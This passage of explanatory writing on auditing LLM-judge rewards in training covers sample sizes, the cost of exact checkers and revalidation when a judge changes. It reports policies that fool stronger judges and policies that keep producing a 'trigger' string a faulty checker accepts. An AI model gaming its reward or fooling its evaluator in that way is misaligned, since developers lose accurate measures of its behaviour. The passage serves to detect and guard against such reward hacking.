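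When an answer key exists, checking 200 answers against it every ten steps adds about 8 percent to the number of responses in a run like those in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. When accuracy is near one third, a sample of 200 has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 reduces it to 1.5. Without a key, the check needs a stronger judge and people who read some of the outputs, since a policy may fool the stronger judge too, as in Liu and colleagues' study.

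Using the trusted check as a reward too is expensive and helps only partly. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of experiments by Egashira and colleagues, training runs that had plateaued with the faulty checker were only delayed when an exact checker replaced it at every tenth step. Preventing collapse required the exact checker at every second step, and the policy still produced the trigger. Once a check is used in training, it is no longer an independent measure of progress, so the developer needs another one.

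The tests have to be rerun whenever the judge changes, because a new version may accept different strings even if its accuracy score is higher. Changing the model under test raises a related problem. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so rates measured on one agent can't be assumed to hold for another. The paper recommends having people check a random sample of the new agent's outputs, but its full procedure hasn't yet been tested on real agents.

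The tester can keep expenses down at this stage by having both the old and new judges grade saved answers from late in the previous run, rather than generating new ones. The tester can also repeat the audit of empty answers and swap the order of responses in any comparisons. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* recommends reporting how many verdicts a program could parse, because parsing failures can look like a change in accuracy. Human labelling is again the main expense. If people check 300 randomly chosen answers that the new judge accepted and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of its acceptances are wrong. This estimate applies only until the policy starts writing differently.
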